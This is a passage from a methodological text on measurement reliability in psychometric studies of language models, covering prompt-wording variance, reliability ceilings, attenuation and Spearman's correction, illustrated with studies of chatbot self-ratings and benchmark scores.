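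The calculation makes sense only if the wordings are interchangeable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions of a prompt to measure the same construct and have the same task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. The paper treats temperature and scoring method as features of the study design. Averaging within one design can't remove the effects of these features, so researchers should either average across designs or report how much the results depend on temperature and scoring method.

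Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, carried out such an analysis for models' stated preferences. The models answered questions about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations, and each outcome appeared in five kinds of prompt:

- One asked for a choice between two outcomes.
- Two looked for the level of a stated cost at which a model stopped collecting points, one using numbers for the levels and the other using words.
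- One asked at what rate the model would trade one outcome for another.
- One asked the model to predict a choice it was about to make.

Hung analyzed five of the eight models because the other three gave too few usable answers. Only 12.4 percent of the variance between the models' rankings of the outcomes was consistent across the five kinds of prompt. The other 87.6 percent was specific to particular combinations of model, prompt and outcome. That share stayed between 78 and 93 percent when any one model or any one kind of prompt was left out. Even averaging over all five kinds of prompt gave a reliability of .348, and Hung estimates that reaching .80 would take about 38 kinds.

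These prompts differ from one another much more than paraphrases do. Asking for a rate of exchange between two outcomes may not measure the same preference as asking for a simple choice between them, and the strict rule on interchangeable prompts would exclude most of the pairs. The result is best taken as evidence that, when the format changes, the model-by-prompt interaction can be several times larger than the part of the score that all the formats share.

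Reliability estimates from so few models are also imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how well a combined safety score would distinguish between models, given four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the instructions and software around a model during a task). For five models, the reliability coefficient was .251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to .879, so the combined score could be anywhere from useless to very good.

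### Reruns and formats in one questionnaire

Contreras found very high consistency by one measure and very low consistency by another. Scores from the two halves of the 30 runs correlated at .965 or higher. The low estimate comes from comparing two types of item that the 25 models answered. For each of 12 candidate dimensions, such as hedging and readiness to apologize, Contreras wrote 20 direct statements and five scenarios. Each scenario describes a user's request and lists four possible replies, scored from 1 to 4, and the model selects the one it would be most likely to give. On average, the statement and scenario scores for the same dimension correlated at −.067, so knowing how a model rated itself did not help predict which replies it would choose.

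The .965 applies to the five final scales, and the −.067 to the original 12 dimensions. This difference can't explain much of the gap between the two figures, because dimension scores averaged over 20 statements and 30 runs should also contain very little rerun noise.

Unreliable scenario scores are an unlikely explanation for the average correlation of −.067. With only five items per scale, a few unusual scenarios could have a large influence, but a noisy measure of a trait should still correlate positively with a good measure of the same trait unless it is almost entirely noise. The 30 runs per scenario averaged out most of the randomness in the answers, and Contreras shuffled the replies each time to cancel any preference for a position. Chance differences between models are also an unlikely explanation. With 25 models, a single correlation has a standard error of about .20 when the true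 value is zero, and the average of 12 correlations varies less by chance than a single correlation.

The other explanation is that the two formats measure different things. A model has to sum up its typical behavior when it responds to a statement, whereas in a scenario it chooses among four finished replies. It may choose the reply that seems best, even if it usually writes something else. Contreras favors this kind of explanation and takes the result as evidence that the formats involve different response processes. Under the strict rule on interchangeable prompts, the −.067 wouldn't count as a parallel-forms reliability, because the answer format changes.

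A further experiment could distinguish these explanations by using several sets of scenarios for each dimension and several paraphrases of the statements. If scores were consistent across the sets of scenarios and across the paraphrases, but not between scenarios and statements, the formats would be measuring different constructs. If scores were inconsistent across the sets of scenarios, the scenario scores would be unreliable. Contreras ran no controlled paraphrase study, so it is unknown whether the parallel-forms reliability of the statements is close to .965 or well below it.

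Whether self-ratings and scenarios measure different constructs matters less for predicting behavior than it might seem. A "verbosity" scale is useful to the extent that it predicts how verbose a model's replies are. If self-ratings don't predict even which written replies a model chooses in the scenarios on the same questionnaire, they are unlikely to predict its behavior in ordinary conversations well. If the two formats are treated as measuring different constructs, their disagreement doesn't count against the reliability of the self-ratings, but researchers can infer less about the model from those ratings. The scenarios may also be the poorer measure, in which case their disagreement with the self-ratings would be weak evidence about behavior.

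### Reversed options in the AuAu benchmark

*AuAu*, a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, reports a much more favorable result for a change of format. Models' scores with the answer options in the original and reversed orders correlated at .93 (interval .86 to .97). This is a parallel-forms correlation across models, and it at first seems to conflict with the many reports that answers change when the options are reversed.

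The .93 refers to scores averaged over 15 questionnaires, which explains much of the conflict. Each model's score is its authoritarian response rate, the percentage of its answers that lean in the authoritarian direction. A switch from "agree" to "strongly agree" does not change this rate, and answers that flip in opposite directions cancel out. Averaging over 15 questionnaires, with ten runs of every statement, also removes most of the noise from individual items. The order of the models can therefore stay almost the same even if many single answers change.

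*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) measured how often a model gave the same answer after the options were reversed, using tests of sexism, racism and moral values. The share of consistent answers was only .28 for Llama 3.1 8B on the racism test and .19 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the sexism test. Most models were acceptably consistent across alternate forms of the tests, judged by the range found in people. The option-reversal figures describe single answers within one model, so they can't be compared directly with a correlation across models. The same set of models could have low consistency on single answers and a high correlation across models.

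The choice of models probably helped *AuAu* too. Its 17 models include four versions of the small model Olmo 3 7B from different stages of training, one of them not yet trained to follow instructions. Response rates on the questionnaires were below 20 percent for some models and above 50 percent for others. With differences this large, moderate error does little to change how the models rank.

The questionnaire scores were stable when the options were reversed, but they didn't predict behavior. For the 14 fully trained models, the developers compared the scores with the rate of authoritarian content in replies to 1,000 realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement about a country's politics. The correlation was .01. They also tried an open format, in which a model wrote out its reasoning about each statement and three other models judged whether it agreed. The open-format scores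 were less stable, with a correlation of .73 between the two option orders, but they correlated .65 with the rate of authoritarian content in the realistic tasks.

| Format of the questionnaire | Correlation between option orders | Correlation with realistic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option | .93 (.86 to .97) | .01 (−.47 to .61) |
| Writing an answer | .73 (.52 to .88) | .65 (.02 to .91) |

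With only 14 models, the intervals in the last column overlap widely, so the advantage of the open format is uncertain. Some of it may also come from the method, because language models judge free text in both the open answers and the realistic tasks, and a version of Gemma 4 was a judge in both. If that judge tends to misread some models' style as authoritarian, the error would raise those models' scores on both measures. The open format, which resembles the behavior more closely, may still be the better predictor, but this comparison can't separate a real advantage from a shared bias.

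The benchmark's questionnaires also varied in internal consistency. Some had alphas above the usual threshold of .70, while others fell well below it. An average over all 15 can therefore be stable even though several of them are weak measures.

### How far apart the models are

In Contreras's data, the standard deviation between models ranges from 0.32 points for deference to 0.66 for responsiveness. Suppose both scales had errors with an SD of 0.3, and treat the two published figures as the SDs of the true scores. The reliabilities would be

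deference: 0.32² / (0.32² + 0.3²) = .53

responsiveness: 0.66² / (0.66² + 0.3²) = .83

These values are somewhat too high. Contreras used one wording throughout, so the published SDs include any model-by-wording variance. The models' scores would differ less if they were averaged over many wordings.

All the models rate themselves low on deference, with scores between 1.01 and 1.98 on the five-point scale. The scale therefore supports the same conclusion about every model, that it describes itself as undeferential, but the narrow range of scores makes it hard to tell the models apart.

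Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) point out in *The reliability paradox* that psychologists use "reliable" in two senses. Experimenters call an effect reliable if nearly everyone shows it, which happens most easily when people hardly differ. Researchers who study individual differences call a measure reliable if it ranks people consistently, which requires people to differ.

Their clearest example is the flanker task, in which people indicate the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows around it. People respond more slowly when the surrounding arrows point the other way, and the size of this delay is a popular measure of self-control. Hedge and colleagues tested students twice, three weeks apart. In their first study, reaction time with matching arrows had a typical error of 24 milliseconds and a reliability of .74. The delay had a smaller error, 15 milliseconds, but a reliability of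 only .40. A rough calculation that ignores practice effects gives the students' true scores an SD of about 40 milliseconds for reaction time with matching arrows and about 12 for the delay. The delay varies less because it is calculated by subtracting one reaction time from another, which removes most of the differences between people.

Companies that train chatbots to be helpful and polite may produce a similar pattern without intending to. The nine models in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* mostly described themselves as agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, and largely rejected statements about dominance or harmful intent. This kind of finding can replicate every time even when the models differ too little for a questionnaire to rank them well. Dominance, however, was one of the scales that separated the models most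 clearly, because Kimi-K2 scored much higher than the rest.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how strongly a reliability coefficient can depend on the material under study. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether short answers to science questions contained each point on checklists of ten points. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. For the 180 answers with complete verdicts, KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no scores, was .522 for the model's verdicts and .523 for the correct ones.

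A judge that made no errors would thus have received practically the same coefficient as one that was wrong on 4.7 percent of its verdicts. The value of about .52 mostly reflects how much the answers differed in quality and how strongly the checklist points correlated with each other. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the model's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised the coefficient. The same number of errors spread at random would have lowered KR-20 to about .47.

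In simulations, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.7 percent and changed only how widely the answers varied in quality. KR-20 rose from .01 for the most uniform set to .68 for the most varied. Doubling the error rate from 10 to 20 percent barely changed KR-20 (.451 and .457) when the answers also varied more in quality.

A questionnaire study scores models instead of science answers, so its reliability coefficient is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the spread of the models' scores. Zhu also warns against using agreement between repeated samples from one prompt to judge whether a model's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. Testing this requires varying the wording.

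## How random error limits the correlation with behavior

Chance can add half a point to a model's self-rated verbosity without making its replies any longer. Across many models, such errors shrink the correlation between trait scores and behavior scores toward zero. Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. Spearman (1910) argued that an estimated correlation has little scientific value if it depends on how efficiently someone happened to measure the two things.

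### Deriving the formula

Write a model's trait score as X = T + E, where T is the true score and E the random error, and its behavior score as Y = B + F, where B is the true score and F the error. The covariance of two scores is the average product of their distances from their means. Because X and Y are both sums, their covariance has four parts:

cov(X, Y) = cov(T, B) + cov(T, F) + cov(E, B) + cov(E, F)

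If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, the last three parts are zero on average. A positive error in the trait score is as likely for a wordy model as for a terse one, so the products cancel. Random error therefore leaves the covariance unchanged.

The variances do grow, because they are averages of squares, and squared errors can't cancel:

V(X) = V(T) + V(E)

V(Y) = V(B) + V(F)

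A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances:

observed r = cov(T, B) / √(V(X) × V(Y))

Reliability is V(T) / V(X) for the trait score, so V(X) equals V(T) divided by the reliability. The same goes for the behavior score. Substituting both into the last equation gives

observed r = true r × √(reliability of trait score × reliability of behavior score)

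where the true r is the correlation between T and B. Schmidt and Hunter (1999) call this the fundamental general formula for the correlation between two measures.

In an invented example, the models' true scores for self-rated verbosity have an SD of 0.5 points, and their true average reply lengths have an SD of 20 words. The two correlate at .40, so their covariance is .40 × 0.5 × 20 = 4. If both measures have a reliability of .50, random error leaves the covariance at 4 but doubles both variances, from 0.25 to 0.50 for the trait and from 400 to 800 for reply length. The observed correlation is then 4 / √(0.50 × 800) = 4 / 20, or .20. The shared variance is 16 percent for the true scores but only 4 percent for the observed scores.

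The same thing happens with real data. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, researchers took pairs of measures with plenty of data and repeatedly used only part of it, which lowered the reliability. They averaged the correlation over 1,000 repetitions at each level of reliability. When reliability was low, this average tended to be lower than the correlation in the full data.

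### The reliability ceiling

The square root in the formula is the reliability ceiling, the largest correlation we can expect between two measures with independent errors. The expected correlation reaches this ceiling only if the true correlation is 1.

| Reliability of trait score | Behavior .3 | Behavior .5 | Behavior .7 | Behavior .9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | .30 | .39 | .46 | .52 |
| .5 | .39 | .50 | .59 | .67 |
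| .7 | .46 | .59 | .70 | .79 |
| .9 | .52 | .67 | .79 | .90 |

The table is symmetrical, so the ceiling is the same whichever measure is the noisy one. If a researcher has an excellent questionnaire (reliability .9) and a poor behavioral task (.3), the ceiling is .52. Even a perfectly reliable questionnaire would raise it only to √.3, or .55, while improving the task's reliability to .7 would raise it to .79.

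Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of .40 and a perfectly reliable criterion (the outcome the inventory is meant to predict). The correlation between the two can be at most √.40, or about .63. For comparison, Lin cites retest reliabilities of .76 to .84 over eight weeks for people who take the BFI-2. With a perfectly reliable criterion, the maximum correlation would then be between .87 and .92.

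True correlations between traits and behaviors are rarely close to 1, so observed correlations should usually be far below the ceiling. If the true correlation were .30, the top of Mischel's range for people, reliabilities of .7 and .5 would put the ceiling at .59 and reduce the observed correlation to .30 × .59, or about .18. An observed correlation well below the ceiling is therefore not evidence of another problem.

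The ceiling also depends on which kind of reliability goes into the formula. In the earlier invented study with one wording and 30 runs, and with a perfect behavior score, the rerun reliability of .995 gives a ceiling of almost 1, while the reliability of .71 across wordings gives a ceiling of .84. The observed correlation is the same either way. Rerun reliability counts odd reactions to the wording as part of the true score, so reactions unrelated to behavior lower the true correlation. Reliability across wordings counts them as error, so they lower the ceiling instead. The wording may therefore have weakened the correlation even when the ceiling from reruns is near 1.

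### Why the ceiling can be higher than the reliability

Psychologists often say that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable, and Lin repeats this rule. It is correct if validity means the share of variance explained in a criterion, but not if it means the correlation with that criterion. In the example above, a measure with a reliability of .40 could reach a correlation of .63, which would explain 40% of the variance (.63² ≈ .40).

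Reliability is the correlation between two equally noisy versions of a measure, so errors in both versions lower it. When a measure is compared with an error-free one, only its own errors lower the correlation, and the limit rises from the reliability to its square root. A measure with a reliability of .50 should correlate at .50 with another version of itself but could correlate at up to .71 with an error-free predictor.

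A survey experiment shows how easily the two limits get confused. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 answer new survey questions in the role of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents. They used these answers to predict how much various groups would differ on each question, then compared the predictions with the answers of 1,161 real residents. To find out how good a prediction could be, they also split the real residents into random halves 1,000 times and measured how well the group differences in the two halves matched.

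For the differences between conservatives and liberals, the two halves correlated at .35. Yet a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on the 2024 survey correlated at .47 with a half-sample, so it predicted one half of the residents better than the other half did. Bafna and colleagues explain that a prediction has no sampling noise of its own. Its correlation with a half-sample can therefore be as high as √.35, or about .59.

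For the differences between full-time workers and the unemployed, the halves correlated at .55, and GPT-4.1 without extra training correlated at .51 with a half-sample. The model's limit is about .74, the square root of .55, so it could improve by much more than the difference between .51 and .55. These are rank correlations, for which the formula is only approximate.

A similar case can arise with questionnaires. When a researcher averages 30 runs of each item, as Contreras did, the trait score has very little rerun error left. It could then correlate at .60 with a behavior score even though the behavior score's reliability was only .50, because the limit would be .71.

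A ceiling is also only as accurate as the reliability estimate used to calculate it. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared language models' ratings of AI-written work with ratings by people with experience in the relevant occupation. They randomly split the workers in each occupation into two halves, and the averages of the two halves correlated at .049. Adjusting for the smaller size of the halves gave a reliability of .093 for the full averages. A perfect measure of the underlying occupation scores would then correlate with the workers' averages at about √.093, or .30.

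They describe the .30 ceiling as "assumption-dependent context, not a universal ceiling". One reason is that the estimate is uncertain: the interval for the correlation between halves runs from .010 to .087, which puts the ceiling between .14 and .40. The ceiling also depends on the level of averaging. The same ratings had a reliability of .731 when averaged over broad job families instead of single occupations, which gives a ceiling of about .85.

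Each answer had only one rating, so the two groups of workers judged different answers. Some of the disagreement between the halves may come from one half having received better answers. A language model that rates all the same answers as the workers is affected by the same chance differences in answer quality. Its ratings could therefore correlate with the workers' averages at more than .30 without any flaw in the data, because the errors in the two sets of scores are not independent.

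### When errors are related to each other

If the errors in the two scores are correlated, the term cov(E, F) in the derivation isn't zero. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, extend the formula to this case. With r(X) and r(Y) for the two reliabilities, their result is equivalent to

observed r = true r × √(r(X) × r(Y)) + error r × √((1 − r(X)) × (1 − r(Y)))

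where the error r is the correlation between the two errors. When both reliabilities are .50, both square roots are .50, and the observed correlation is simply the average of the true correlation and the error correlation.

| True correlation | Correlation between errors | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| .40 | 0 | .20 |
| 0 | .40 | .20 |
| −.20 | .60 | .20 |
| .40 | .80 | .60 |
| .40 | −.40 | 0 |

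An observed correlation of .20 can thus come from a moderate true relation, no relation or a negative one. In the fourth row, the observed correlation is above both the true value and the ceiling of .50. In the last row, errors in opposite directions hide the relation completely. *The Assumption of a Reliable Instrument and Other Pitfalls to Avoid* (Nimon, Zientek and Henson, 2012) lists the belief that measurement error always weakens correlations among the common mistakes about reliability.

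Weak true correlations are the most vulnerable, because even a small correlation between the errors can outweigh them. In studies of language models, errors could become correlated if the questionnaire and the behavioral task run in the same conversation, because one early chance answer can influence everything after it. Separate conversations remove this link, but they don't help if the same judge scores both measures, as one version of Gemma 4 did in the *AuAu* tests. Both measures could still look highly reliable, because such a judge repeats its misreadings.

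### When errors are related to true scores

The derivation also assumes that errors are uncorrelated with true scores. This holds by definition for random error, because a model's errors average zero whatever its true score. A model with a true score of 4.9 on a five-point scale has little room to score higher, so its errors are smaller and more lopsided than those of a model near the midpoint, but they still average zero.

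The assumption can fail when a researcher takes the true score to be the model's real level of the trait. For example, acquiescent models will score too high on a forward-keyed warmth scale, and they may also give way to users more often in a test of sycophancy. The error in the warmth score is then related to the behavior, which could produce a correlation between warmth and sycophancy even if the two are unrelated. According to *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, errors that depend on the true value or on the outcome can bias an association in either direction. The attenuation formula describes only random error, so it doesn't account for this bias.

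### Curved relations

The usual correlation coefficient measures how closely points follow a straight line. The attenuation formula holds whatever the shape of the true relation, because its derivation doesn't assume one. But if the relation is curved, the true correlation understates its strength, and so does the correlation that the ceiling implies better measurement could achieve.

Suppose that models with very low caution scores give unhelpful answers to medical questions because they guess, and models with very high scores do so because they refuse. If the curve relating caution to helpfulness is symmetrical, the correlation between them is zero. It would stay at zero even if the scores were perfectly reliable, although caution would then predict helpfulness well. A scatterplot should reveal the curve, but random error in the caution scores makes it harder to see, because it mixes cautious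 and incautious models together and flattens the bend. The *Toolkit* paper notes that curved relations in general look more linear when the predictor contains random error.

### Small samples can exceed the ceiling

The formula gives the expected correlation, which a study would approach as it added more models. The correlation observed in a single study can exceed the limit by chance, although Lin writes that it "cannot exceed" the limit.

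In the verbosity example, the expected correlation is .20 and the ceiling is .50. With 25 models, the standard error is also about .20. If the scores are normally distributed, roughly one in 20 such studies would find a correlation above the ceiling. If the true correlation were 1, the expected correlation would equal the ceiling, and about half of such studies would find a correlation above it.

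In a single sample, the observed correlation can far exceed the ceiling calculated from that sample's reliabilities. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation that used realistic values from tests of self-control and a true correlation of .80. The observed correlation was 1.72 times the ceiling in the most extreme simulated sample and 0.38 times the ceiling in another. Part of this spread comes from the reliabilities, which also vary by chance from sample to sample.

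Averaging more measurements of each model doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only a few models. Saccenti and colleagues show this with ten chemical measurements of each of five fish extract samples. When they used one randomly chosen measurement per sample, the correlation between two parts of the signal could fall anywhere from −1 to 1. Averaging several measurements per sample narrowed the range considerably, but a lot of variation remained because there were still only five samples.

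Adding models, by contrast, makes the estimated correlation more precise but does not correct the attenuation. With 2,500 models instead of 25, the standard error in the verbosity example would be about .02, but the estimate would settle near .20 rather than the true .40.

### Regression slopes

Some studies report a regression slope instead of a correlation. The slope is the expected change in behavior for a one-point difference in the trait score, such as the number of extra words per reply. Random error affects it differently. The slope for predicting Y from X is

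slope = cov(X, Y) / V(X)

Random error in the behavior score changes neither the covariance nor V(X), so it doesn't bias the slope, although it makes the estimate less precise. Random error in the trait score increases V(X) and shrinks the slope, which is called regression dilution. As *Reflection on modern methods* explains for medical data, the expected slope is the true slope multiplied by the trait score's reliability, not by its square root.

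In the verbosity example, the covariance is 4 and the variance of the true trait scores is 0.25, so the true slope is 16 words per point. The effects of adding error to each score are as follows:

| Which score contains error (reliability .50) | Slope, words per point | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | .40 |
| Behavior score only | 16 | .28 |
| Trait score only | 8 | .28 |
| Both | 8 | .20 |

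The two middle rows have the same correlation, but the slope is correct in one and half its true size in the other. A study with a noisy behavioral task and a very reliable questionnaire can therefore find a weak correlation and still estimate the slope without bias. Standardizing both scores first removes this advantage, because the slope of a regression with one predictor then equals the correlation.

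The smaller slope, 8 words per point, is the right one for predicting a new model's reply length from an equally noisy questionnaire score. When a model scores one point above average, on average only half of that difference is real, so the 16-word slope would predict too large a difference in reply length. The 16-word slope is the right one for describing how reply length relates to the trait itself. Predictions become biased when the new scores are more or less reliable than the scores used to estimate the slope. For example, a slope estimated from single runs of a questionnaire would be too shallow for scores averaged over 30 runs, which contain less error.

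With several predictors, random error can also make a slope too large. *Random measurement error*, which uses heart disease risk factors as its example, shows that the slope for one predictor may shrink, grow or stay the same, depending on how the predictors relate to each other and to the outcome. Suppose that more capable models both write longer replies and rate themselves as wordier. A researcher can include capability in the regression to separate its effect from that of self-rated verbosity. But a noisy measure of capability removes only part of its effect, and some of the rest ends up in the slope for self-rated verbosity. That slope could then be too large even if the questionnaire had no random error.

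## Correcting an observed correlation for unreliability

If random error shrinks a correlation by a known factor, dividing by that factor undoes the shrinking. Spearman proposed this correction for attenuation in 1904:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of trait score × reliability of behavior score)

The denominator is the reliability ceiling. In the earlier verbosity example, dividing the observed correlation of .20 by the ceiling of .50 gives the true value of .40. The result estimates the correlation between true scores, and the choice of reliabilities determines what those true scores are. If a questionnaire's reliability comes from identical reruns, its true score is the average over unlimited reruns with the same wording, and the corrected correlation applies to that average.

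### The correction applied to 25 models

Contreras corrected the correlations for five scales of chatbot habits. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user, deference covers staying within instructions and withholding judgment, and boldness covers being original and opinionated. Guardedness covers caution, and verbosity covers unrequested extras such as disclaimers and offers to continue. The 25 models, from 17 developers, had answered each of 300 items 30 times.

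For the behavior scores, the 151 human raters gave 906 ratings of 300 replies, about three per reply. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) also judged all 2,500 replies on the same five statements. None judged replies from its own company's models.

The correction requires the reliability of both the questionnaire scores and the human ratings. For the questionnaire, Contreras used the agreement between the first and last 15 runs, which was at least .965. For the human ratings, he randomly split each model's ratings into two halves, correlated the two sets of 25 averages and repeated this 1,000 times. Averages of half the ratings are less reliable than averages of all of them, so he adjusted the result upward with the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with the number of ratings. The estimated reliabilities of the full ratings were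 between .31 and .62.

In the table below, the last column is a rough calculation that divides both ends of each published 95 percent interval by the ceiling.

| Scale | Observed correlation | Reliability of ratings | Ceiling | Corrected correlation | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 (−.21 to .46) | .47 | .68 | .26 | −.31 to .67 |
| Deference | −.10 (−.54 to .23) | .31 | .55 | −.18 | −.99 to .42 |
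| Guardedness | −.14 (−.49 to .16) | .62 | .78 | −.18 | −.63 to .21 |
| Boldness | .10 (−.33 to .47) | .50 | .70 | .14 | −.47 to .67 |
| Verbosity | .40 (−.18 to .70) | .31 | .56 | .71 | −.32 to 1.26 |

For verbosity, the ceiling is √(.994 × .31), or .56, so the corrected correlation is .40 / .56, or about .71. For guardedness, the ceiling is √(.975 × .62), or .78, and the corrected correlation is −.14 / .78, or −.18. Correction raises the average of the five correlations from .09 to .15, and most of that increase comes from verbosity.

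### Guardedness

Guardedness gives the most informative of the weak results because its ratings are the most reliable. Its ceiling is .78, so a strong true correlation would have had a good chance of showing up. A true correlation of .40 would give an expected observed correlation of .40 × .78, or .31, and the observed correlation of −.14 is more than two standard errors below that. The upper end of the corrected interval is .21 for guardedness and .42 or higher for the other four scales.

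People's guardedness ratings correlated .63 with those of the language-model judges, the highest agreement on any scale. Dividing by √.62 to correct for noise in the human ratings raises the correlation to .80. People and judges largely agreed on which models were cautious, but the models' self-ratings did not match. Claude Opus 4.6 rated its own guardedness almost two standard deviations below the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations above average.

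Only four of the 20 prompts were meant to bring out caution. On those four, self-rated and human-rated guardedness correlated at .35 (−.05 to .62), and the correlation was positive on each prompt separately. This may be chance, because the result rests on six to nine ratings per model and is not statistically significant after adjusting for the five scales tested. But self-rated guardedness could still predict how guarded models are when replying to delicate requests, even if it predicts little about their caution in everyday replies.

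### Verbosity

The high corrected correlation for verbosity, .71, depends heavily on the reliability of the ratings, which is hard to estimate precisely. The questionnaire's reliability is close enough to 1 to leave out of the calculation. If the reliability of the ratings were .20 instead of .31, the corrected correlation would be .40 / √.20, or about .89. With a reliability of .45, it would be about .60.

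Errors of that size are quite possible. A full reliability of .31 means the two halves of the ratings correlated at only about .18, and with 25 models a correlation that small has a standard error of about .20. Repeating the split 1,000 times averages out the differences between splits but doesn't reduce the error that comes from having only 25 models.

The language-model judges' verbosity ratings, which correlated .53 with the human ratings, provide a partial check on the lower figure. If the errors in the two sets of ratings are independent, the expected correlation can't exceed the square root of the human ratings' reliability, so that reliability should be at least .53², or .28. But the interval around .53 runs from .11 to .82, so this check is weak too.

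More importantly, the interval around the observed .40 includes zero, and no correction can change that. Analyzing each prompt separately gives better evidence of a real relation. The correlation between self-rated and human-rated verbosity averaged .22 across the 20 prompts and was positive on 13 of them, which would be unlikely by chance (p = .008). Leaving out any one developer's models changed the overall correlation to between .20 and .47, so it doesn't depend on a single company. Some relation probably exists, but it could be anywhere from slight to very strong.

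### Zeros, impossible values and wider intervals

The correction divides an observed correlation by its ceiling, so a zero correlation stays zero and a negative one stays negative, though critics sometimes describe the correction as a way to manufacture strong results. If all five true correlations were equal and the scales differed only in reliability, the scales with the highest ceilings should show the highest observed correlations. In Contreras's data, guardedness has the highest ceiling but a correlation of −.14, and the largest correlation is for verbosity, which has one of the two lowest ceilings. Five imprecise correlations can't settle much, but there is no sign in them that noise in the ratings explains the difference between the weak scales and the strong one.

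Karl Pearson, who developed the standard correlation coefficient, rejected Spearman's formula in 1904 because it could produce correlations above 1, which happens whenever the observed correlation is larger than the ceiling. For verbosity, this would happen if the rating reliability were below .16, since √.16 is .40. Defenders of the formula usually reply that the corrected value is an estimate and can fall outside the possible range by chance, just as the observed correlation can exceed its ceiling. That's a fair defense, but researchers should still look for the cause of a value above 1, because the reliability estimate may be too low or the two measures may share errors. Some researchers cut the value back to 1, which hides the problem.

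The formula can also give no answer. When Contreras looked only at the four prompts for responsiveness, the reliability of the ratings was −.01, so the formula would require the square root of a negative number. Yet these ratings correlated −.42 with self-rated responsiveness, with an interval (−.66 to −.12) that excludes zero. A measure that is all independent noise should correlate with nothing, so either the −.42 is a coincidence or the reliability estimate is wrong. Contreras treated the result as a lead for later research, which seems right.

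Another objection, that the correction magnifies sampling error, is correct. Dividing by .56 makes the verbosity interval 1.8 times as wide. The corrected interval in the table runs from −.32 to 1.26, which includes most possible correlations and extends past the maximum of 1. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the reliability of .31 as exact. If a researcher reports .71 without an interval, readers see a correlation that looks stronger than .40 but can't tell that it is less precise. The remedy is to test more models rather than collect more ratings of the same 25.

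### Comparing two corrected correlations

The correction is often more useful for comparing correlations than for estimating a single one. Self-rated responsiveness correlated .53 with the language-model judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. The difference was significant (p = .042), and Contreras took it as a hint that models' self-descriptions and language-model judges' ratings reflect a common notion of helpfulness that people don't share.

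However, the significance test compared the raw correlations, and the human ratings are noisy. Suppose the self-ratings were equally correlated with the true scores behind both sets of ratings, and the judges, who rated 100 replies per model, made no random errors. The expected correlation with the human ratings would then be .53 × √.47, or about .36. The human ratings' lower reliability could therefore account for about half of the gap between .53 and .18. The remaining gap is about one standard error.

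A second test in the paper does allow for noise in all three measures, and it did not rule out that a single shared trait could produce the three correlations. The warning against validating self-reports with language-model judges alone is sensible either way, but the evidence that the judges share a bias with the questionnaire is weaker than the gap suggests.

### Which reliability to divide by

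Critics and defenders of the correction agree that its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the reliabilities used in it. If a reliability estimate is too high, the correction is too small. Contreras estimated the questionnaire's reliabilities from reruns of identical prompts, so the correction does not account for any uneven effects of wording.

Suppose, for illustration, that the reliability across wordings were .50 for every scale. The corrected correlation for responsiveness would rise to .18 / √(.50 × .47), or .37, while guardedness would fall to −.25 and verbosity would reach 1.02. Lower reliability moves each corrected correlation further from zero without changing its sign, so even a very wording-sensitive questionnaire wouldn't turn the guardedness result into support for self-report. The impossible value for verbosity suggests that either its wording reliability is above .50 or the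 observed .40 is partly luck.

The reliability of the human ratings may also be too high. Because each reply had about three ratings, both halves of a split often contained ratings of the same reply. One unusually long answer could therefore raise a model's verbosity score in both halves and be counted as a stable trait. Each model's score rests on only 7 to 19 different replies, so such chance variation could matter. The reliability for a fresh set of replies would probably be lower, which would make the correction larger.

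A correction can also be too large if reliability is underestimated. The inflated correlation is harder to distrust because the correction looks like extra care. Writing about medical research in the *British Medical Journal* in 1996, George Davey Smith and Andrew Phillips warned that a careless correction can distort an estimate more than leaving it uncorrected.

### True scores, constructs and practical use

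Psychologists also disagree about what a corrected correlation describes. Schmidt and Hunter argued in 1999 that researchers should routinely correct for unreliability, since theories are about traits, not noisy measurements of them. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2002, in *True scores, latent variables, and constructs*, that this argument confuses a true score with the trait it is supposed to represent.

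For verbosity, the corrected correlation of .71 describes how self-ratings relate to the excess information that human readers perceive on average, not to reply length. Self-ratings correlated only .12 with the number of words per reply (interval −.23 to .47), and there is little noise in the word counts to explain this, because each count averages 100 replies. The correlation with the number of unrequested offers of further help was somewhat higher (.35, interval .01 to .64). All of these are reasonable measures of verbosity, and the correction doesn't determine which of them a theory of verbosity should use.

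A more practical objection is that nobody has access to perfect measures. A company that wants to choose a terse model has the questionnaire as it is, errors included, and a correlation between ideal measures may promise more than that questionnaire can deliver. For this purpose, psychologists who study hiring tests commonly correct only for errors in the outcome:

one-sided corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of behavior score)

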